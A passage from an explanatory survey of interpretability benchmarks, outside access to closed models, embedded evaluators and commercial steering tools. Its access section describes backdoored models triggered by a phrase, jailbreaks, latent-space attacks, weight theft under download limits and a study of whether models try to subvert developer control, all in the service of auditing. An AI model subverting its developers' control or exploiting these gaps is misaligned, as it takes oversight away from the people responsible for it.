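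InterpBench also patches the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. These components can still add a constant, so a method based on zero ablation might wrongly count them as part of the circuit.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections one by one and drops those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep. An earlier comparison had not settled which was better. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to connections, did poorly. A version of EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, was competitive with ACDC. But each InterpBench model does only one task, so the results are weak evidence about circuits in a model that packs many features into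 the same space.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a transformer and generate artificial activations for testing SAEs:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, cᵢ is its strength (usually zero) and b is a fixed offset. The standard version has 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average. Some features are common, but most are rare. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

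Since the true features are known, the benchmark can score each latent by how well it detects the feature closest to it. The score is F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974, so more accurate detection was possible.

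Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit the part of the activation still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their latents got worse. These SAEs were apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

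The benchmark works best as a minimum requirement. Its features are linear directions by design, which is the case SAEs are built for, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and the designers had to guess.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of a real model's activation that holds one fact about an entity and nothing else. Suppose a method picks out part of an activation in Llama 2 7B as the place where a city's continent is stored. The test copies that part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" into a run on "Paris is in the continent of", and the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying it into a run on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer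 as "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute where the answer changes as it should. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

A method that changes nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation. One that replaces everything about the city gets roughly 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolation. Both average about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than either. A perfect score may be impossible, because the model may not store two related attributes separately.

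The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with some entities or prompts held back for testing. The best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), the technique that pyvene uses to learn a direction from examples. Huang and colleagues trained it to change the chosen attribute and preserve the others at the same time.

### MIB: finding circuits

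*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods across a wider range of tasks: the John-and-Mary task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers upload their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set.

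In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top fraction k, patches the rest with activations from a second prompt and computes the faithfulness of the resulting circuit Cₖ:

f(Cₖ) = (m(Cₖ) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. The second prompts are fixed, which removes one of the choices that can change a circuit's score. The benchmark then combines results from circuits of different sizes into two measures, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

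CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

If f is 0.5 for circuits with up to 20% of the connections, 1.2 for those with 20% to 50%, and 1 for anything larger, then CPR is 0.1 + 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.96 and CMD is 0.1 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.16. Circuits in the middle range do the task better than the full model, which raises CPR, but this difference from the full model also makes CMD worse. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes.

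These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column gives the AUROC on an InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better.

| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Gemma 2 2B | Colours, Gemma 2 2B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
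| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
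| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients over inputs ranked first on average. Circuits built from whole components do badly, partly because including a component means including all of its outgoing connections.

Exact patching produced the strangest result, with the best score on GPT-2 small but a worse score than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each connection alone, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination. The evidence comes from a single small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a low CMD means a method has found the right circuit.

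A community competition in November 2025, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), compared ten methods from four teams and produced new leaders. Nikankin and colleagues did especially well on CMD. Their method recalculates the importance scores on resampled prompts and drops connections whose effect keeps switching between helpful and harmful. It scored 0.04 or lower on the John-and-Mary task in all four models, but did worse than plain EAP on the colour questions in Llama (0.45 against 0.09). Mondorf and colleagues got the strongest CPR results by averaging the scores of four methods, though they covered only three of the 11 combinations of model and task.

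Large CPR values need careful interpretation. Integrated gradients over inputs has a CPR of 3.20 for the John-and-Mary task in Gemma 2 2B, so the circuits it finds favour the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does. Its CMD on the same task is 0.04. CMD is always at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1, which is 2.20 here, so the two scores can't come from the same circuits. The benchmark presumably selects connections differently for each measure, so a researcher who wants to publish one circuit has to choose which measure to select for.

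### MIB: finding variables

The other track tests whether a method can find a specific variable inside an activation. In a multiple-choice question about colour, for example, the model might first work out the position of the right option (say, fourth) and then look up its letter. To tell these two variables apart, the test takes a second question, with different letters and the right option in a different position, and copies part of its activation into the model's run on the first question. If that part holds the position, the model should answer with the first question's letter at the new position. If it holds the letter, the model should answer with the letter of the second question's right option.

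The table shows how often Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted answer, as a percentage averaged over layers:

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | City's continent (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 | 77 | 75 |
| Selected single dimensions | 84 | 63 | 66 |
| Selected SAE latents | 73 | 51 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 57 | 52 | 63 |
| Whole activation | 61 | 44 | 48 |

DAS has an advantage because it uses the labelled examples to learn new directions, while the selection methods only use them to choose from a fixed list. Comparing latents with single dimensions of the residual stream is fairer. The Gemma Scope latents did slightly worse in that comparison, a poor result for dictionaries meant to provide better units than single dimensions.

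In the 2025 competition, one team improved on these scores with nonlinear maps. A flexible enough map could construct a variable from other information instead of finding one that the model uses, so a high score from such a method is harder to interpret.

### SAEBench: do the usual scores predict anything?

Developers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs to find out whether this predicts performance on other tests. Their eight measures include RAVEL, automated interpretability, feature absorption and these three:

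- Sparse probing tries to detect a known concept, such as a text's sentiment, from one or a few latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class suffers.

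The usual scores were a poor guide to overall performance. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures. They also scaled best, with absorption worsening only slightly as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while it worsened more in most other designs. These results are for Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions poorly.

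Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, tested its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), and SCR and TPP failed. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin also used the true features in SynthSAEBench to build a perfect SAE. At the standard setting of ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Matryoshka SAEs came first on both discredited measures, but also on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and SynthSAEBench, so their lead looks real. Small improvements are much harder to establish. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested levels, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different SAE won with each seed.

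The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and was added to SAEBench after the benchmark was published. But a measure can give repeatable scores and still be too easy to score well on. Chanin cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretability and causal editing.

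### AxBench: detection and steering

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with simpler methods for the same tasks. It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, with examples written by a language model with and without each concept. It tests how well a method detects a concept in new text and how well it makes the model include that concept in answers to unrelated instructions.

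For steering, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An answer with a 0 on any rating, such as fluent text that ignores the instruction, scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
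|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction per concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels appear to have been a large part of the SAEs' detection problem, since choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, though it did not improve steering. The detection test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the model's internals, so a high score is weak evidence that a method has found how the model represents a concept.

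Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored about 0.6 on that model. Prompting scored about 1.07 in AxBench and stayed ahead in the new tests.

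Randomly chosen latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as before, so the reply supports a narrower claim than the one in its full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The narrower claim is that some latents steer well and a user with labelled data can find them. Part of the gain probably came from simpler concepts, since prompting also improved with the new labels. But the gap between SAE steering and prompting in how well they included the concept nearly closed, which simpler concepts alone wouldn't explain. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the automated judge gave some answers a 0 for including the concept when they clearly contained it.

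### Where the benchmarks agree, and what they leave untested

Methods that learn from labelled examples beat SAEs on every benchmark here that compares them directly. But these benchmarks favour the supervised methods, because each test starts from a concept that somebody has already named. One of the main reasons to train an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and none of these benchmarks measures how well SAEs do that. For detecting or controlling a known concept, a probe or a prompt is the better starting point. For open-ended exploration, SAEs have to be judged by what researchers have found with them.

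The benchmark results also consistently show that a method can be good at detecting a concept but bad at controlling it. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. SAEBench and SynthSAEBench both found that good reconstruction does not guarantee good latents.

A circuit with a good score, such as a CMD near zero, identifies the connections that matter for a task, but not what any of them computes. MIB's variable track comes closer to an explanation because it tests a specific algorithm. For addition, Mueller and colleagues proposed that models carry the one, as people do on paper. If so, replacing the carried 1 with a 0 in 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma 2 2B, no method did better than chance at finding such a variable, and in Llama 3.1 8B the best averaged 54%. Either the methods missed the carried digit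 or the models add in some other way, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two.

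## Access to closed models and commercial feature control

MIB, AxBench and the other benchmarks run on open-weight models because the tests require reading and changing activations. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private, so outsiders can study those models only as far as the companies allow.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three grades. With black-box access, a user sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals and fine-tuning on the user's own data. White-box access adds gradients, the ability to change activations, and fine-tuning with a loss function of the user's choice. Each grade opens up different interpretability experiments:

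| Access | Grade | An experiment it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | black | Swap a name in the prompt and count how often the answer changes |
| Token probabilities | grey | Measure the logit difference before and after the swap |
| Fine-tuning | grey | Train briefly on a skill the model seems to lack, to see whether it was hidden |
| Activations, read only | grey | Train a probe or an SAE |
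| Activations, read and write | white | Patch or steer |
| Gradients | white | Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching |
| Weights | white | Compare attention heads directly by their weights |

If a service reports token probabilities, one run gives the probability p of an answer directly. Otherwise, users have to estimate p by sampling, and an estimate from n sampled answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.01, reducing the error to a tenth of p takes about 9,900 samples.

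Probabilities also give the logit difference used in the patching experiments, because the softmax denominator cancels:

ln p(Mary) − ln p(John) = z(Mary) − z(John)

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.03, the log-probability difference is ln 20, or about 3.0. A researcher with this access can measure how much swapping the names changes a closed model's preference. Finding which layer carries the name from one position to another still requires activations.

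The fine-tuning experiment needs a control. If fifty examples bring out a skill, the skill may have been hidden in the model, or the model may have learned it from the examples. Running the same fine-tuning on a model known to lack the skill helps to distinguish these cases.

A developer can give outsiders white-box access without giving them a copy of the weights, by running their experiments on its own servers and returning the results. Most proposals for wider access are based on this idea.

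### The case for going beyond sampled text

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Charnock and colleagues draw on heavily. An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular phrase, an auditor who doesn't know the phrase will almost certainly miss it. Charnock and colleagues cite Casper's finding that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting such backdoors and for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

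An auditor with access to a model's activations and gradients doesn't have to guess which phrase triggers a dangerous behaviour. A latent-space attack searches directly for a change to the activations that produces the behaviour. If no change of reasonable size does so, that is better evidence of safety than a long list of failed prompts. A successful attack is less conclusive, because it may have produced activations that no real prompt could cause. The main evidence that such methods find more than black-box tests comes from open-weight models, where researchers can compare the two.

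Deeper access also makes a developer's claims easier to check. A developer might report results only with its safeguards switched on, or pick its best runs. An outsider with control over sampling and continued access to the same version of the model could repeat the test. Access to old versions also helps interpretability researchers, because a probe or dictionary trained on one model may not work on its replacement.

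According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Bucknall and Trager argued in 2023 that researchers need "structured access" interfaces that are more transparent than commercial ones. The developer decides which operations to offer and to whom, which gives it an option between offering only a chat window and releasing the model for public download.

How much an auditor gains from white-box access depends on the available methods. The benchmark results are a reason for caution, since a classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as the best activation-based methods. An auditor with white-box access and a poor probe could be more confident than one with black-box access without being more accurate.

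### Why developers hold back

Someone who gets a model's weights has the result of the entire training run and can remove the model's safeguards. Smaller leaks also matter, and researchers have already recovered some model parameters through restricted interfaces. Charnock and colleagues cite cases involving embedding layers and details such as hidden-state width. They expect access to activations and gradients to make this kind of reverse engineering easier.

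Giving evaluators access to a closed model carries risks even if they steal nothing. Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Findings about how to get past a safety filter are dangerous if they leak. A firm that evaluates several developers might also accidentally pass one developer's methods to another.

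The remaining objection is that access takes staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the visitors, often just before a release. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had at most a week, which is enough to run an existing set of prompts but leaves little time to build and check new tools for an unfamiliar architecture.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of every operation, confidentiality agreements and work on the company's premises. They also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already commission external assessments that no law requires. That inference is weak because those assessments are mostly black-box tests, and volunteering for them is little evidence that companies would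 find white-box tests worthwhile. The argument from safeguards is more persuasive, although nobody has shown how well they work against a determined insider at an evaluation firm.

### Sending the experiment to the model

NDIF already works the way structured access requires, since researchers send experiments to the model and get back only the chosen results. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes extending this to closed models as a middle way between secrecy and release. A company could let outsiders run experiments without releasing the weights. It could also correct or withdraw the model later, which is impossible once people have copied it.

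The main technical safeguard is a limit on how much data users can download. Bau argues that legitimate experiments need only very small downloads, so even all of a service's users together would need many months or years to steal a large model, long enough for the operator to notice.

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. If a provider limited each user to a hypothetical 10 MB per day, one thief would need almost 550 years to download the model, and a thousand working together would need about 200 days. A patching sweep over 126 layers and ten positions returns 1,260 numbers, or about 5 KB, which is well under the limit.

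Dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are harder to obtain under this download limit. The activations that Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking took up many times as much space as the model itself, so a researcher would have to train the SAE on the servers of the closed model's developer. Even the 151 MB SAE for Gemma 2 2B would take 15 days to download.

A data limit also does not stop leaks of a few bytes. The width of the residual stream is one number, and nnsight exposes it from the start in the empty copy of the model on the user's computer. A company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would want an interface that hides this. The limit does not prevent misuse either, since instructions for an attack can be very short. The operator would still have to decide who may use the service and what they may run.

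Bau also describes a commercial reason for companies to take part. Businesses that build products on a closed model would invest more if they could inspect and control it, but they don't want to give their fine-tuning data to a developer that may compete with them. Bau therefore suggests that neutral organisations host the models. NDIF's service, which the US National Science Foundation funds, would be the first.

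The argument is plausible, but it came from a group building the infrastructure, and it isn't clear that developers have accepted it. All four models on NDIF's home page in June 2026 were open-weight. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead invited the evaluators into their offices to access the models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic defined a new arrangement in which evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow training and talk to staff. Anthropic and one of its partners, the consulting company Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

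In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

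OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Host | Published access | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | "employee-like", including internal tools | not specified |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | not specified |
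| METR | OpenAI | sampling from checkpoints of one large training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | not specified |
| Transluce | OpenAI | a handful of models with raw chains of thought, and internal alignment tests | not specified |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | analysis of models on Goodfire's own platform | yes |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a project in which Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. This is a clear case of an outside organisation studying the internals of a closed model. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns along the way, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

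Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI looked into buying the company, which Anthropic has backed. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Outsiders can't repeat Goodfire's experiments, so they have more reason than usual to care who paid for them, though none of this makes the results wrong.

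METR's terms at OpenAI mention sampling from checkpoints, which produces only text and doesn't expose the model's internals. On Charnock's scale, sampling from checkpoints and reading raw chains of thought (a model's written reasoning before the company filters or summarises it) both count as black-box access. The evaluators may still learn much more than earlier testers did, since they also see training records and internal test results.

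In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, which is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce accepts no payment. It can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will get the complete report.

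Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. One question is whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. A probe on activations could help answer this, but the published terms don't specify whether Apollo can use one.

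The public criticism has mostly concerned other restrictions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI responded that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Conversations with staff may well be more useful than activations for a safety audit, but they can't replace activations in mechanistic research.

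Government institutes have tested closed models for longer. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK institutes and given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model. OpenAI later described similar access to early versions of GPT-5. These accounts show that testers had access before release, but not whether they had access to activations or weights.

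Researchers may also be able to study a closed model by taking a temporary job at the company that developed it. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer during a fellowship at Anthropic, but people use it on open-weight models such as Gemma, so the library doesn't show what fellows can do with Claude. Researchers on a fellowship or secondment must also follow the company's rules, and the company decides what to publish.

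### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed set of rules, but it is voluntary. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show this another way. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

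The Code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain what this means in practice. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to their own levels of access:

- black-box access with minimal information for best practice
- grey-box access with substantial information for the state of the art
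- white-box access with comprehensive information for more innovative processes

If they are right, a company can satisfy the Code without giving anyone access to its model's activations. The match is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. This is several times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

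From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information from developers, request access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Access to a model can mean an account on its ordinary interface, so it is unclear from this alone whether regulators can inspect internals.

The commitments in the United States are also voluntary. Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September 2026, as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a partnership could involve any of the kinds of access in the table above, from sampled text to Goodfire's analysis of internals, so the pledge is not evidence that auditors will get white-box access.

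### Ember: selling control through latents

An ordinary customer has little chance of becoming an embedded evaluator. On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched a commercial alternative called Ember, which it described as the first hosted interpretability API. Ember let customers change a model's latents without running the model or training a dictionary themselves. It supported two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so it made interpretability easier to use but didn't provide access to any closed model.

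Goodfire had trained an SAE for each model. Customers sent prompts to the hosted model and chose which features to turn up or down while it answered. Finding the right features among tens of thousands and setting their strengths was the hard part. A mode called Auto Steer did both from a short description of the desired behaviour.

Goodfire doesn't give its editing formula in the announcement. A standard way to change a latent from its current value f to a chosen value f* is:

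h′ = h + (f* − f)d

Here h is the residual stream and d is the latent's decoder direction. If h = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and the latent's activation goes from 0.5 to 2, the edit adds 1.5d and gives (2.9, 2.2). The edit changes only the chosen latent's contribution, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the stream.

Ember could also apply edits conditionally. In Goodfire's example, the software strengthened a refusal feature when it detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks. Goodfire tested this on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset and claimed that it drastically improved robustness without affecting performance, speed or cost.

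How useful such a filter is depends heavily on how often it flags harmless prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and the detector catches 90% of jailbreaks but also fires on 1% of harmless prompts. In 100,000 prompts, it would catch 90 jailbreaks and increase refusal on 999 harmless requests, so more than 90% of its interventions would be mistakes. Testing the detector only on jailbreak prompts would not reveal this problem.

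The third use was classification. Goodfire built a small decision tree on three latents, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", that classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. A person can read the whole tree, which is an advantage over most classifiers. The accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common each sentiment was, since always guessing the most common one might be nearly as accurate.

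Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it filtered prompts and answers. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. This is a sensible precaution for a commercial service, but it removed many of the features a safety researcher would look for first. Goodfire later released SAEs for download, which researchers can use without the hosted service.

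### From Ember to Silico

By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for interpreting many kinds of models and the Llama service as an early application. The company now promotes a different product, Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Prospective customers must request access.

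Silico is meant for people who train or fine-tune models, including models for biology and robotics. They can use it to look for features that depend on accidental patterns in the data, or for signs that a model needs more training. The research firm Verdantix describes a macOS version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on the customer's own infrastructure. A company with a closed model can therefore examine it without sending the weights to Goodfire, but this doesn't help people who can only access the model through an API.

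Goodfire charges enterprise customers $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with its chief technology officer. Its research projects for individual clients, which include support from Goodfire engineers, can cost more than a million dollars. Neuronpedia lets anyone steer Llama 3.3 70B and other open-weight models with latents for free, but offers less help in turning the result into a product.

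### Whether it beats prompting

Goodfire claims that steering can do things a prompt can't. After steering Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought, Goodfire argued that prompts generally affect a model's output but not its underlying reasoning. This contrast is too strong, because a reasoning model writes its chain of thought in response to the prompt. Steering does let an operator turn a latent up or down partway through the reasoning without adding any text. Goodfire has demonstrated this but hasn't shown that it gets better results than a well-written instruction.

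The best independent evidence on feature steering is still AxBench, where prompting and lightweight fine-tuning both beat steering with SAE latents. In a later test on one of the same Gemma models, better-chosen latents narrowed the gap, but prompting still worked better. Both studies used public SAEs and did not test Ember, whose Auto Steer mode might choose latents better than AxBench did.

A customer who wants a model to adopt a style or mention a topic should start with a prompt, then try fine-tuning if the prompt isn't reliable enough. Latents are more attractive when the customer wants to see what a classifier relies on or needs to change a model's behaviour partway through an answer. Even then, it is worth testing a plain instruction on the same prompts, which takes an afternoon and costs very little.

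## Teaching materials, maintainers and funding

Goodfire's customers pay for Silico's upkeep. The open libraries, dictionaries and courses are free to use, so their upkeep depends on grants, employers and volunteers. The courses also depend on the libraries, because an exercise stops working when a package it imports breaks.

### The ARENA exercises

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a free set of coding exercises and a four-to-five-week programme in London. Callum McDougall, who also wrote SAE Visualizer, founded it. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists 12 exercise sets in ARENA's interpretability chapter. Learners first write a transformer from scratch. Then, according to ARENA's README on GitHub, they use TransformerLens to find induction heads in a two-layer model.

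The usual test for induction heads is to give the model a string of random tokens twice. The first copy is unpredictable, so with 50,000 equally likely tokens the best possible loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. In the second copy, an induction head can predict each next token by attending to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. If the string has 50 tokens, the head attends 49 positions back, which shows up as a diagonal stripe in the attention pattern.

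The same exercise set covers composition scores, which measure from the weights alone how strongly a first-layer head feeds a second-layer one:

C = ‖W_read W_write‖ / (‖W_read‖ ‖W_write‖)

W_write describes what the first head writes to the residual stream, W_read describes what the second head reads from it, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. C is 1 if the first head writes along a single direction and the second reads only that direction, and 0 if the second reads only a perpendicular direction.

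Another set reproduces a well-known Anthropic result on superposition. A toy model has to store five features in two dimensions, and if the features are rarely active, it places them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so reading one feature picks up cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of each neighbour. The other two contribute cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. A small negative bias can remove the interference from the neighbours as long as only one feature is active at a time.

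*New ARENA material* (2026) describes several sets that McDougall added in early 2026. In one, learners build an attribution graph without circuit-tracer or Neuronpedia. They write the hooks, the backward passes that compute how much one node influences another, and the code that prunes the graph. They then switch to circuit-tracer. In other sets, learners replicate work on probes for truth and deception, or use activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

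Kaieda found that tensor shapes caused more trouble than the mathematics, especially in code that rearranges several dimensions at once. Most of the chapter ran on an Apple laptop, though the exercises on larger Gemma models may need more memory or a rented GPU.

### Nanda's tutorials and the demonstration notebooks

Neel Nanda wrote much of the early teaching material, and was producing resources to help build the field when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines the field's terms, gives intuitions and links to longer explanations. Around the start of 2023, he also published a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty so that beginners could pick one to work on.

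TransformerLens comes with demonstration notebooks that run in a browser. One retraces the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task. The original circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, in seven categories. The notebook openly gives up some rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. That is reasonable for a lesson in exploring a model, but a learner who uses the same method for a paper still needs to run slower, more rigorous tests.

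The quick-start examples for nnsight also use GPT-2, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The Gemma Scope 2 notebook has to use newer models because Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries fit only Gemma 3.

Other courses repeat the same exercises:

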